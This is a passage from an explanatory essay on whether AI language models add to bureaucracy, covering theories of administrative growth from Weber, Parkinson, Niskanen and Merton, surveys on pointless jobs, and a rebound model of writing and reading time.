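# Does AI add to bureaucracy? Paperwork, review and compliance in professional work

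## Administrative work, red tape and the claim that AI adds to them

Administrative work means preparing the minutes, invoices, timesheets, applications, audits and reports that organisations use to keep track of what they do. Doctors, lawyers, teachers, engineers and scientists all do a lot of it alongside the work they trained for. Since the early 2020s, they have been able to use AI language models, which write text and computer code on request. These models can draft in seconds a report or a claim that used to take an afternoon.

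Some critics expect AI to increase paperwork rather than reduce it. They argue that people will produce more documents because AI makes them easier to write, that others will have to read and check them, and that organisations will write new rules to cope. Elgan (2026), in *AI 'productivity pollution'*, compares the effect to that of the chemicals once used to cool refrigerators, which gave each household a safer appliance but collectively damaged the ozone layer. Whether the critics are right depends both on measurements and on what counts as pointless work, which people disagreed about long before computers.

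### Overhead, bureaucracy, red tape and burden

Administrative overhead is work that supports, records, coordinates or controls an organisation's main work without being part of it. In a hospital, setting a broken arm is main work, while booking the operating room, writing up the notes and sending the bill are overhead. The term is not a criticism, since a hospital that kept no notes would be dangerous.

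Bureaucracy is an insult in everyday speech, but the German sociologist Max Weber used the word as a description. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he meant administration by trained, salaried officials who work in a hierarchy, apply general rules regardless of who is in front of them, and keep written files. Weber thought this was the most efficient way to run anything large, but he also feared that it would shut people in an "iron cage" of rules. If an office acts through documents, a machine that produces them with almost no effort changes the material the office works with. People have long complained about the volume of that material. Kurzman, in *In Praise of Bureaucracy*, quotes Charles Dickens on a Britain "bound hand and foot with red tape" and Mao Zedong on government offices where "instructions proliferate".

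According to Fortune, red tape is named after the ribbons that once bound legal papers. In 1993 the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman defined the term more strictly, as rules that "remain in force and entail a compliance burden" but do nothing for their purpose, which excludes tiresome rules that work. Pérez (2022) notes in *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* that most empirical work on the subject starts from this definition.

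Administrative burden is the effort that people who must go through a procedure spend learning about it, complying with it and enduring it. Wikipedia's *Red tape* distinguishes this burden from red tape because good rules impose it too. For example, a safety audit at a car factory is overhead, but it is red tape only if it does nothing for safety. The supplier who fills in the forms for the audit bears an administrative burden either way.

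The political scientist Herbert Kaufman thought it was hard to call rules useless because people disagree about which ones are. His best-known line, quoted in Moynihan's *What David Brooks Gets Wrong about the Time Tax*, is that "one man's red tape is another's treasured procedural safeguard." Kaufman conceded that rules cause delays, costs and mess. But according to Brookings' summary of his book *Red Tape*, the same rules keep tainted food off the shelves and secure benefits for the elderly, the disabled and disaster victims. Similarly, an official who already knows which firm she wants may find it a nuisance to collect three bids before signing a contract, but the requirement protects firms she has never heard of.

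Bozeman responded by adding a second definition, stakeholder red tape, for rules that serve no objective a particular group values. Under this definition, the same rule can be red tape for the official and a safeguard for the bidders. Kaufman's remark does not apply to rules that serve nobody. Whether a rule serves anybody is a question of fact, and Moynihan observes that people rarely investigate it. They argue about an office's purpose but seldom measure its results.

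### Graeber's theory of pointless jobs

The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs* (2013) that whole jobs served no purpose. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted that technology would bring a 15-hour working week by the end of the century. Graeber wrote that machines did take over much of the farming and manufacturing, but people kept working long hours because administration grew to fill them, including financial services, corporate law, human resources, public relations, and the management of universities and hospitals. His evidence was a set of US employment figures in which professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service workers grew from a quarter of the workforce in 1910 to three quarters in 2000. That category is far too broad to show how much administration grew, since it includes nurses and teachers, whom Graeber himself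 considered indispensable.

A profit-seeking firm should not pay people to do nothing, and Graeber knew that this was the puzzle. In the essay he answered that the cause was moral and political, since a population with time on its hands threatens those who rule it. His 2018 book *Bullshit Jobs* has a more developed account, which he called managerial feudalism: firms that live by appropriating wealth, in finance above all, spend part of it on retainers, much as feudal lords did. He defined the jobs in question as work "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious" that even the person doing it cannot justify it, and must pretend otherwise. He sorted them into five types:

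- Flunkies make someone else look or feel important, like a receptionist at a firm that has no visitors.
- Goons pressure or deceive people for an employer, who often needs them only because rivals have them. Lobbyists, telemarketers and corporate lawyers were his examples.
- Duct tapers clean up after a fault that the organisation could simply repair.
- Box tickers produce the paper that lets an organisation claim to be doing something it is not doing.
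- Taskmasters supervise people who need no supervision, or invent work for them.

Box tickers and goons matter most for the argument about AI. Box tickers mostly produce text that few people read closely, which is the easiest kind to automate. Where two sides employ goons against each other, each has reason to buy any tool the other has bought.

### How many workers call their jobs useless

Lines from the essay appeared on posters in London in 2015, and YouGov then asked British workers whether their jobs were meaningful. *More than a third of British workers say their job is making...* (2015) reports that 37% of working British adults said their job was not making a meaningful contribution to the world, 50% said it was, and 13% were unsure. YouGov repeated the question with 5,889 workers in *Overall, one third of Britons say their job is not making a...* (2024), and 33% said their job was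 not. The figure for American workers was lower, at 24%, in YouGov's *24% of American workers say that their job does not make a...*.

Graeber treated the first poll as confirmation. He reasoned that if 37% of jobs are pointless and 37% of the remaining jobs exist to support them, slightly more than half of all labour is waste, though the figure is actually about 60%. In *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022) reply that he broke his own principle that workers are the best judges of their work. A cleaner in a pointless office who thinks her own job pointless is already counted in the 37%, and if she thinks it useful, Graeber should not have overruled her. They also object to the poll's wording, and are surely right to, because a bus mechanic can be certain that buses need mending and still hesitate to say that he contributes to the world.

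Their own figures come from the European Working Conditions Survey, which interviews people at home and asks how often they have "the feeling of doing useful work". Of 29,784 employees across 28 EU countries in 2015, 4.8% answered "rarely" or "never", down from 7.2% in 2005. Graeber had predicted a large and rising number, and that the useless jobs would be in offices. The ranking by occupation was nearly the reverse. Labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport were the most likely to give those answers, at 15.2%, compared with 9.7% of refuse workers and 1.9% of business and administration professionals.

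Dur and van Lent (2019), in *Socially Useless Jobs*, used a question closer to what Graeber meant. The International Social Survey Program asked workers whether they agreed that "My job is useful to society". In 2015, 8% disagreed and another 17% neither agreed nor disagreed. The share who disagreed had been 6% in 1989, 10% in 1997 and 6% in 2005. It moved with recessions and showed no trend.

| Source | Place and year | What workers judged | Share answering in the negative |
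|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Britain, 2015 | A meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| YouGov | Britain, 2024 | The same | 33% |
| YouGov | United States | The same | 24% |
| Dur and van Lent | 37 countries, 2015 | Usefulness to society | 8% |
| Soffia and colleagues | EU, 2015 | How often work feels useful | 4.8% |

Much of the spread in the results reflects how the questions are worded. The higher the standard a question sets for a job, the more people say theirs doesn't meet it. Results also vary with the country and the answer options. The European data count workers who "sometimes" feel useful as useful, while a yes-or-no poll has no middle option.

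There is better support for Graeber's idea about occupations than for his numbers. *'Bullshit' After All?* (Walo, 2023) re-examined the idea using a 2015 survey of 1,811 Americans, 19% of whom said they "never" or "rarely" felt that their work was useful and did their community and society some good. Among people whose jobs were equally routine, independent and well managed, workers in business, finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless, according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. Office assistants were 1.6 times as likely and managers 1.9 times. This is compatible with the European ranking, because hard conditions can make a labourer's work feel futile, and office jobs stand out once the comparison accounts for those conditions.

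All these surveys are about whole jobs, which limits their value as evidence about paperwork. Many tasks could be useless even if few jobs are. For example, a nurse who would never call nursing useless may spend part of every shift on forms that she believes nobody reads, and the European survey would still record her as always doing useful work.

### Three tests of value

People who say a piece of work has no inherent value may be applying any of three tests, and a document can pass one and fail another.

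Graeber relies on workers' own judgement of whether their jobs are useless. This test is easy to apply, and workers often know things that their managers do not. But someone in the middle of a long process may never see where their work ends up. Soffia and colleagues tentatively suggest that the feeling of uselessness has more to do with poor management and toxic workplaces than with the work itself.

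Another test is whether the work serves the organisation's purpose. Bozeman's definition applies this test to rules. An organisation can stop the task and see what goes wrong, or look for signs that someone uses the work. Researchers at Stanford's RegLab looked for signs of use in the reports that state laws require public agencies to write. They collected download figures for these reports in California, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

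The most demanding test is the gain to society after subtracting private gains that cancel out. If two firms each hire a lobbyist to win the same contract, each lobbyist may be worth the salary to the firm that pays it, but the public gets one contract either way. Economists call such effort rent-seeking. Dur and van Lent list it among the possible causes of socially useless jobs, and found that more than 14% of finance managers and of sales, marketing and public relations professionals denied being useful to society. Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, used the same idea to explain slow productivity growth in a Project Syndicate column reprinted by Naked Capitalism (2018). He argued that displaced workers may move into jobs that arise from competition for income and status. Pure cases are rare, however. Opposing lawyers fight over a fixed sum, but they also help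 a court to find out what happened. Graeber granted that there "can be no objective measure of social value".

Suppose an engineer spends three hours at the end of each month on a status report, has never had a reply from head office, and considers the report a waste of time. Head office compares forty such reports and twice a year catches a project that is about to run late, so the report serves the company's purpose. It might do so even if nobody opened it, because writing down what is overdue may help the engineer notice something she had missed. The blogger varunprajan similarly suspects that much of the value of reviewing an experiment's design comes from filling out the template beforehand. Whether the report benefits society depends on the project. If she is replacing a water main, an early warning of delay benefits everyone on the street. If she is working on a campaign whose only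 effect is to take customers from an equally good rival, her company's gain is the rival's loss, and society gains nothing from the three hours.

An AI tool that drafts the report from the project files saves the engineer three hours. Head office loses nothing as long as the draft is accurate, but the engineer misses anything she would have noticed while writing it.

### The argument in four steps

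The argument that AI adds to administrative work has four steps. All four could be true and total hours could still fall, if people save more time on writing than they lose to extra reading and compliance.

1. AI makes one step of the work cheap, usually the drafting. Timed comparisons would count against this if people who use AI, and correct its output to their normal standard, took as long as people who write unaided. Some critics come close to saying so. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, reports the view of Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, that the effort of checking offsets the gains from AI. If the writer does that checking, the document was never cheap and there is no surplus of documents to explain. Drafting is cheap mainly for the worker who sends the draft on unchecked.

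2. People produce more of what has become cheap. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) gives the reasoning for public offices: people submit a request when they expect to gain more than it costs them, so a lower cost should bring more requests. Economists call the general pattern rebound, and Parkinson's law, the old maxim that work expands to fill the time available, points the same way. beSpacific's *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (2026) carries an extract from the *Harvard Business Review* on an eight-month study in which AI tools intensified work instead of reducing it. The evidence against this step would be a flat count of documents, of unchanged length, in offices that adopted AI, next to similar offices that did not. A rising count does not prove waste, however. Some governments tolerate or even deliberately keep burdens that hold down claims, and when more people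 who are entitled to a benefit apply for it, the benefit is doing its job.

3. Someone else must read, check or answer the result. A memo that takes twelve colleagues ten minutes each costs two hours of reading, however fast its author produced it. A report described in New America's *AI Risks Creating a 'Demand Machine' for Governments, Report Warns* makes the point about local government, where easier requests bring up needs that friction used to hide and give officials "more and often different work". Checking is also hard to bound: Feigh notes that a writer generally knows when a piece is done, while a checker does not know whether there is an error to find. This step would fail if recipients' time on reading and replying stayed level as the volume rose. That could happen because the documents were clearer, because software dealt with them, or because everyone had stopped reading them.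 Only the last would be a poor advertisement for the documents.

4. Organisations add rules to cope, such as duties to disclose the use of AI, limits on submissions and extra reviews. Moynihan describes the habit in public bodies, where each failure brings a new layer of accountability on top of the old ones. Against this step would count organisations that answered the surplus by dropping a requirement, or whose new rules replaced old ones hour for hour. AI can help with the pruning. New York's state government has used the RegLab's software to turn its statutes into data, so that staff can go through the reports the law demands and look for ones to reform.

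## Why organisations add rules, staff and reports

Organisations were adding paperwork long before software could write it. Social scientists have explained this in several ways, and they disagree about what limited the growth. If the main limit was the labour of writing, software that reduces this labour allows paperwork to grow faster. If people write reports because a regulator, an auditor or a colleague demands them, the effect of the software depends on what those people ask for next.

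### Parkinson's law

The best-known explanation began as satire. *Parkinson's Law*, an essay in *The Economist* by the British naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955), opens with the maxim that work expands to fill the time available. It gives the example of an elderly lady who spends a whole day on a postcard that a busy man would finish in three minutes. Parkinson then proposed his law, that the number of officials grows at much the same rate whether their work increases, shrinks or disappears.

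He gave two reasons. The first is that officials want subordinates, not rivals. Suppose an official, A, feels overworked. He could resign, share the job with an equal, B, or ask for two assistants, C and D. B would compete with him for promotion, and a single assistant would soon be nearly his equal, so he asks for two. When C and D complain of overwork, each gets two assistants, and seven people now do what A did alone.

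The second reason is that officials make work for each other. For example, official E receives a letter and passes it to F, who drafts a reply for C, who rewrites it and consults D. The draft eventually reaches A, who stays late to strike out the additions and sends the reply he would have written by himself.

Parkinson's main evidence came from the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy.

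| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

Parkinson expected the objection that aircraft and submarines had made the navy more complicated to run. He replied that this might explain the extra technical staff in the dockyards, but the number of clerks in London had grown about twice as fast. He found the same pattern in the Colonial Office, which grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, when colonies were becoming independent.

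He then put the law into a formula for any department not at war:

x = (2kᵐ + p) / n

Here x is the number of new staff needed each year, k is the number of officials who seek promotion by appointing subordinates, m is the hours spent answering internal memos, p is the years between appointment and retirement, and n is the number of units the department actually administers. Dividing x by the existing staff, y, and multiplying by 100 gives the yearly percentage increase in staff, which he said would always fall between 5.17% and 6.56%.

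Parkinson's formula is a joke. It adds a number of years to a number of people raised to the power of hours, and if ten officials seek promotion, one more hour of memos multiplies the first term by ten. *Parkinson's Law* (2023), a blog post, corrects the formula by replacing it with ordinary exponential growth. If a staff of k doubles N times during a career of p years, it needs N × k × ln 2 / p new people a year, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Three doublings in a 40-year career give growth of 5.2% a year, close to Parkinson's figure. But finding N requires measuring how fast the staff grew, so the corrected formula describes the growth without explaining it.

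Parkinson's figures are weaker than they look. He divided the Admiralty's total increase by 14 years to get 5.6% a year, but compound growth was about 4.2%, below the range he said was invariable. His formula excludes departments at war, but his Admiralty period includes the four years of the First World War. For the Colonial Office, he left out 1939 to 1947, when more than half of the increase took place. The Colonial Office may also have had more work to do when it was winding up the empire than when it was running it.

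Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, built a model in which a bureaucracy can shrink as well as grow. Each year a junior official has a chance p of promotion, and each promotion brings in r new juniors. A share γ of officials quit. Leaving retirement aside, the number of juniors is multiplied each year by

1 − γ + (r − 1)p

because a promotion takes one person out of the junior ranks and puts r people in. If 1% quit, 5% win promotion and each newly promoted official appoints two juniors, the junior staff grows by 4% a year. If each appoints only one, it shrinks by 1%. A department can therefore stop the growth by limiting appointments. The model makes Parkinson's story consistent, but its creators did not fit it to staff records, so it is not a test. They did collect data on another of his conjectures, that committees stop working well above about 20 members.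 Across 197 countries and territories, larger cabinets went with lower human development and less political stability. That may only mean that unstable countries have more factions to seat.

If A wanted his subordinates C and D for the standing they gave him, he will still want them when a machine can draft his reply in a minute. They can also use the machine to send him far more drafts than before. On this theory, AI leaves staff numbers unchanged and increases internal correspondence. However, it weakens A's excuse for hiring, which was overwork, because a finance director who knows that software writes the letters may not believe him.

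### Bigger budgets or better jobs

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), the American economist William Niskanen assumed that the head of an agency tries to make its total budget as large as possible. He argued that salary, power, reputation and patronage all rise with that budget. The agency offers the legislature a year's output for a lump sum, and the legislature must accept or reject the whole offer rather than buy services one at a time. The first units of output are worth much more than they cost, and the agency can use that surplus to pay for later units that are worth less than they cost.

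Suppose the first unit of output is worth a and each further unit is worth b less. Total cost is cQ + dQ², where Q is output. The most that the legislature would pay for Q units is aQ − bQ²/2. The agency expands until its costs use up that whole sum, at

Q = 2(a − c) / (b + 2d)

or until an extra unit is worth nothing, at Q = a/b, whichever comes first. In Niskanen's example a is 200, b is 1, c is 75 and d is 0.25. A competitive industry would produce 100 units. The agency produces 167 and spends about 19,400.

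Cheaper drafting lowers c. If c falls from 75 to 50, output rises to 200 and the budget to 20,000. Any further fall changes neither, because the legislature already has every unit it values. If c were 25, the agency could do the same work for 15,000 but would still collect 20,000. Niskanen pointed out that an agency in this position has no reason to find out its lowest possible cost, let alone reveal it. So an office short of money would use AI to produce more reports, while one with plenty would absorb the saving, and neither would return any money to taxpayers.

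The budget-maximising model assumes that officials want larger budgets, and the evidence for that is mixed. The political scientist Julie Dolan surveyed senior US federal officials and members of the public in 1996 and 1997, in a study reported in Government Executive (2002). The officials wanted more spending than the public did on only two of 15 government programmes, the environment and foreign aid. Officials at the health department wanted less spent on health care and child care than the public did. However, people may answer a survey differently from how they bargain over their own budget. Miller and Moe objected to another part of the model, arguing that budget-maximising officials need not produce too much, because the outcome also depends on how the legislature behaves.

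The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy suggested that senior officials care more about interesting, high-status work than about money. They would rather advise ministers than run a benefits office, so they accept smaller budgets and hand routine work to others. He called this bureau-shaping. It seemed to fit Britain's Next Steps reforms, which from 1988 moved much of the government's routine administration into separate agencies.

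Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested the idea using interviews with 77 serving and retired senior civil servants from four departments. They concluded that politicians had driven the reforms, that some officials liked managing, and that senior officials ended up doing more management than before. The last finding is a reason for caution about delegating paperwork to AI. A bureau-shaper would gladly delegate it, and senior officials might then handle less routine text. But someone has to supervise the delegated work, and in Whitehall the senior officials who were supposed to be relieved of that work ended up supervising it.

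### Rules that become ends in themselves

In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1957) described officials who are attached to the rules rather than to gaining staff or money. He began with the reliability that Weber had admired. A large office needs people to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow the rules strictly and rewards them with pensions and promotion by seniority. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake, which Merton called the displacement of goals. The habits that generally make the office efficient then make it inefficient when a case comes up that the rule-makers did not foresee, because officials cannot adapt.

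Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau refused him because he had left the country, even though he had travelled on an American ship as a member of an American expedition. The bureau had a reason, since counting the expedition's base as American soil would have meant ruling on a territorial claim, which was not its job. Merton considered the refusal a ritual, though Kaufman might have considered it a safeguard, and Merton offered no measurements of how often each is the case.

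If Merton is right, making documents easier to produce helps bad rules survive. People complain about a form that takes an afternoon, and their complaints occasionally get it removed. Nobody is annoyed enough to campaign against a form that software fills in within a minute. The clerk who used to fill it in by hand might also have noticed when it did not fit the case.

Merton also repeated an observation that officials who resent a domineering political chief may bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read. This once took many officials working together, but one could now do it alone with AI.

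### Procedures for outsiders

Merton's officials believe in their rules, but many organisations keep rules that nobody believes in. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many procedures exist to satisfy outsiders, which would explain why researchers kept finding organisations that did not work as their own charts and procedures described. Laws, professional bodies, courts and public opinion all shape expectations of what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. An organisation that adopts these things looks responsible and finds it easier to get money and avoid charges of negligence, whether or not they improve its work.

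Following such procedures exactly would often get in the way of the work. Organisations therefore keep the procedures for appearance and do the work separately, a practice called decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting too closely and trust their staff to do the job. A school, for instance, might have a detailed curriculum policy but let its teachers teach as they see fit.

The theory is hard to test because organisations can come to resemble each other for many reasons. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers treated similarity between organisations as the reason practices spread, when Meyer and Rowan had meant it as the result.

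Decoupling implies that organisations will adopt more policies when AI makes them easy to write, and that the gap between paper and practice will widen. Yet a manager who lets AI write a plan that everyone will file unread saves an afternoon. The total time spent on administration could therefore fall even as the number of documents rises, because nobody relied on those documents in the first place.

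In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors cannot watch every operation or lesson, so they check that the hospital or school has a system for controlling quality and that its records show the system at work. Staff must then produce those records. Power saw two ways for this to go wrong. Staff may keep the audit file separate from their real work, which is a form of decoupling, or the audit may colonise the work, so that people concentrate on whatever leaves a record.

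AI makes complete records easy to produce, which could make them less useful as evidence. If every hospital can produce a perfect file, auditors can no longer use the file to tell careful hospitals from careless ones. They might then ask for something harder to fake, such as signed proof that a person had reviewed each entry, and compliance work would grow again. Or they might inspect a sample of the work itself instead of the file, which would be an improvement. Power's argument is based on British cases and does not measure how many hours audits take, so it provides little evidence about which response is more common.

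### How rules accumulate

Rules can also accumulate without anyone wanting more of them. In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou studied most of a century of Stanford University's written rules. They treated a rule as an organisation's stored answer to a problem. A dispute over exam grades leads to a rule, and the next dispute needs no new one. In *Limits to Bureaucratic Growth* (1998), Schulz found that new rules appeared more slowly as the stock of existing rules grew. This is evidence against the idea that rules lead to more rules at an ever faster rate, though it comes from a single university.

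In this account, how fast new rules appear depends on how often new problems arise, and many problems come from outside the organisation, through new laws or technologies. AI creates many of them, such as students handing in machine-written essays, and also makes rules easier to draft. Rules about AI should therefore appear quickly at first, then more slowly once they cover the common cases. The total number of rules still rises unless somebody repeals old ones.

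### Why people rarely remove anything

Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse, Andrew Hales and Leidy Klotz of the University of Virginia published experiments in 2021 on why people so seldom take things away. In one, which Converse describes in UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, participants saw a Lego figure under a roof that rested on a single small support. They could earn a dollar by making the roof strong enough to hold a brick, minus 10 cents for each piece they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the support and let the roof sit on the base below. According to Science News Explores' *Most people will add something*, 40 of 98 participants did so. When the researchers reminded another 99 that "removing pieces is free", 60 did.

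Participants in both groups already knew that removal was free, so the reminder worked by bringing the option to mind. In other tasks, people added more when they were distracted, which suggests that adding is a mental shortcut. Adams speculates that people also get credit more easily for additions.

The researchers found the same tendency in a real organisation. Meyvis and Yoon report in *Adding is Favoured over Subtracting in Problem Solving* that when a new university president asked for suggestions for improving the university, only 11% involved removing a rule, practice or programme. If each suggestion had an equal chance of adoption, the university would gain eight new things for every one it dropped.

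Later experiments suggest that the habit of adding is less universal. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, repeated two of the tasks with small groups of Swedish and American adults. The adults showed no preference for adding on neutral versions of a puzzle about making a grid symmetrical. In the Lego task, a bias appeared only when the researchers counted people who both added and removed pieces as adders. Most of the people who did both were American.

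Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, found that people are more likely to remove things when removing takes less effort than adding. In one of their grid experiments, 66% of participants added squares when adding and removing took equally many moves, but only 29% did when removing took fewer. If AI lets people meet a requirement in a minute, abolishing that requirement saves them very little work.

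Language models may also prefer adding to removing. Uhler and colleagues gave similar tasks to people and to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model added in 96% of cases, compared with 54% for people. The older GPT-4 lengthened a summary 76% of the time when told to "edit" it and 96% of the time when told to "improve" it. *More is More* (2024) reports a preference for adding in most of the models and tasks tested, but two models tended to shorten summaries when improving them. GPT-4 got almost none of the grid puzzles right, so its answers there are poor evidence of a preference. All of these models are also now well out of date. If current models behave the same way, a manager who asks for an improved travel policy will get a longer one. She can ask for a shorter one, but if the Lego results carry over to offices, she may not think to do so.

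### Larger organisations need more coordination

The theories so far explain how administration can grow when the work has not, but often the work has grown too. In the conventional view, which goes back to Weber, administration expands because organisations get larger, use more complicated technology and depend on more outsiders. Meyer and Rowan accept this as part of the explanation. If ten people all have to keep each other informed, 45 pairs must talk. With twenty people, the number of pairs rises to 190. If all twenty report to a coordinator instead, they need only twenty channels, so she can easily be worth her salary.

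Studies give mixed evidence on whether administration creates more administration, which would make administrators a growing share of staff. Frederic Terrien and Donald Mills found in 1955 that larger school districts in California employed a larger proportion of administrators. Peter Blau found the opposite in US state employment agencies in 1970. Larger agencies had more departments and levels, which required more supervision, but each supervisor could handle more people doing similar work. The second effect was stronger, so the administrative share fell as agencies grew.

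Both studies compared organisations of different sizes, whereas John Freeman and Michael Hannan followed Californian school districts over time in a 1975 paper. When the number of teachers rose, the number of administrators rose with it, but when the number of teachers fell, the number of administrators fell more slowly. A district that had grown and then shrunk therefore had more administrators per teacher than it started with. This may be as much of Parkinson's law as the evidence supports. Parkinson's example was a navy that had just shrunk, but his claim that staff multiply regardless of their work is much stronger than the finding that their numbers are slow to fall.

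If overhead exists mainly to coordinate work, AI should reduce it, because a shared summary can replace a meeting and one person can keep track of more projects. An organisation might use that capacity to take on more complicated work, which would raise its overhead for a good reason. The asymmetry suggests that if AI makes administrative posts unnecessary, the posts will disappear more slowly than the work did.

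### What each theory predicts

The theories disagree most about whether anyone gets the saved hours back.

| Theory | Why administration grows | What happens when documents become cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson | Officials want subordinates and make work for each other | More internal correspondence, no fewer staff |
| Niskanen | Agency heads want larger budgets | More output or hidden slack, no smaller budget |
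| Bureau-shaping | Senior officials want interesting work | They delegate routine text, and others supervise it |
| Merton | Officials come to value rules for their own sake | Bad rules last longer because they hurt less |
| Meyer and Rowan | Outsiders expect proper procedures | More documents that nobody uses, possibly fewer hours |
| Power | Auditors check records | Fuller records, then demands for harder proof |
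| March, Schulz and Zhou | Each new problem leaves a rule behind | A burst of rules about AI that later slows |
| Neglect of subtraction | People do not think of removing things | Additions continue, and removal saves less |
| Coordination | Larger and more complex work needs it | Less overhead for the same work, or more ambitious work |

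## Cheaper documents and the number of documents

Most of these theories predict that people will write more when writing takes less time, but not how much more. Staff who write twice as many reports, each in a tenth of the time, still save time. That saving is lost only if the number of reports rises far enough, or if colleagues spend long enough reading them. The classic account of this kind of rebound is about coal.

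### Jevons and the coal furnaces

The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient engines would lead Britain, which depended on coal, to burn more of it. People who feared that coal would run out took comfort in engines that did the same work with less fuel, but Jevons thought this "wholly a confusion of ideas".

Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns is the number of works multiplied by the tons each one uses. If furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts investors, who build more furnaces. The price of iron then falls, and customers buy more. In Scotland, ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold, so they must have been making over thirty times as much iron. Jevons did not separate the effect of lower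 fuel costs from other causes of rising demand for iron, such as population, which had roughly doubled since the start of the century.

Jevons also described Thomas Savery's early steam engine, which burned so much coal that it was too expensive to run and so used none. People already wanted cheap power, but nobody knew how much until later engineers lowered its cost. An office may likewise have dozens of analyses, complaints and proposals that nobody writes because each would take an afternoon. Its managers cannot tell how many there are until writing them takes less time.

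Household fires, which burned about a third of the coal, were an exception. Jevons thought that most of the coal people saved at home would remain for later generations, presumably because a family with a warm room does not want a second fire in it. The demand for some documents is limited in a similar way. A hospital writes one discharge summary for each patient and a company files one set of accounts a year, however little work they take. Making these documents easier to produce can make them longer but does not increase their number.

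### When cheaper writing takes more time

Coal has no readers, but documents usually do. Let a be the time it takes to write one document, and v the total time that all its readers spend on it. Q is the number of documents people write, which depends on a. Total effort is then

T = Q × (a + v)

Suppose a falls by 1%. The number of documents rises by some percentage ε, which economists call the elasticity of Q with respect to a. The time each document takes falls too, but by less than 1%, because reading takes as long as before. It falls by a/(a + v) of a percent. Total effort therefore rises if

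ε > a / (a + v)

Calculus gives the same answer. The derivative dT/da equals Q × [1 − ε(a + v)/a], and when it is negative, reducing a raises T. If nobody reads the documents, v is zero and ε has to exceed 1, as it would for coal. The longer people spend reading, the smaller the rebound needed to cancel the saving.

If a team writes ten reports a week, and each takes an hour to write and half an hour to read, the team spends 15 hours a week on them. If AI then cuts the writing to 6 minutes, each report takes 36 minutes in all instead of 90, and the saving disappears once the team writes 25 reports a week, 2.5 times as many. With a constant elasticity ε, a tenfold fall in writing time multiplies the number of reports by 10^ε, which is 2.5 when ε is about 0.40.

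| Elasticity | Reports a week | Hours writing | Hours reading | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 2.5 | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 60 |

With an elasticity of 0.7, the team spends half as long writing as it used to, and its members could truthfully say that AI saves them writing time. Yet the total time reports take up has doubled. Asking people how long they spend writing is therefore a poor way to find out whether an organisation has saved anything.

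The result also depends on how far writing time has fallen. In this example, the first small fall raises total effort only if ε exceeds 0.67, but once writing takes 6 minutes, a further fall raises it if ε exceeds just 0.17. If ε is 0.4, total effort first drops to about 13 hours, when a report takes 20 minutes to write, and then climbs back to 15 as writing time keeps falling. A firm could therefore find a real saving in a careful trial of a mediocre AI tool and lose it after buying a better one.

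When a document has many readers, even a weak rebound in the number of documents can cancel the time saved in writing them. If twelve colleagues each spend ten minutes on a memo, their total time, v, is 120 minutes. If the time to write the memo then falls from 60 minutes to 6, sending 43% more memos cancels the saving. That increase requires an elasticity of only 0.15 with respect to writing time.

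Writers have little reason to hold back, because other people spend the time reading. Economists call a burden that falls on somebody else an externality. Suppose that all the benefit of a report goes to its writer, and that she can measure it in minutes. When a report took an hour to write, she wrote only those worth more than 60 minutes to her. Now that a report takes 6 minutes, she writes any worth more than that, while the organisation spends 36 minutes on each. The new reports worth between 36 and 60 minutes are a gain for the organisation, and those worth between 6 and 36 are a loss. The overall effect depends on how many new reports fall into each range.

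This model treats v as fixed, but it rarely is. Readers skim when they have too much to read, and software can summarise reports for them. If reading time also fell to a tenth, the team could write ten times as many reports before using up the time it had saved. v rises, however, if the writer passes on workslop, meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real work. The model also doesn't determine ε, which probably differs between annual accounts and emails. The history of earlier office technologies doesn't provide a value for ε either, but it shows what people did when documents became easier to produce.

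### More documents and longer ones

Consumption of common office paper rose by 14.7% between 1995 and 2000, according to Conversable Economist's *The Paperless Office* (2012), although many people in the 1980s and early 1990s had expected computers to replace it. Sellen and Harper, in *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2002), found that organisations used 40% more paper on average after adopting email. They attributed this to how people use paper, which is easy to carry and handle.

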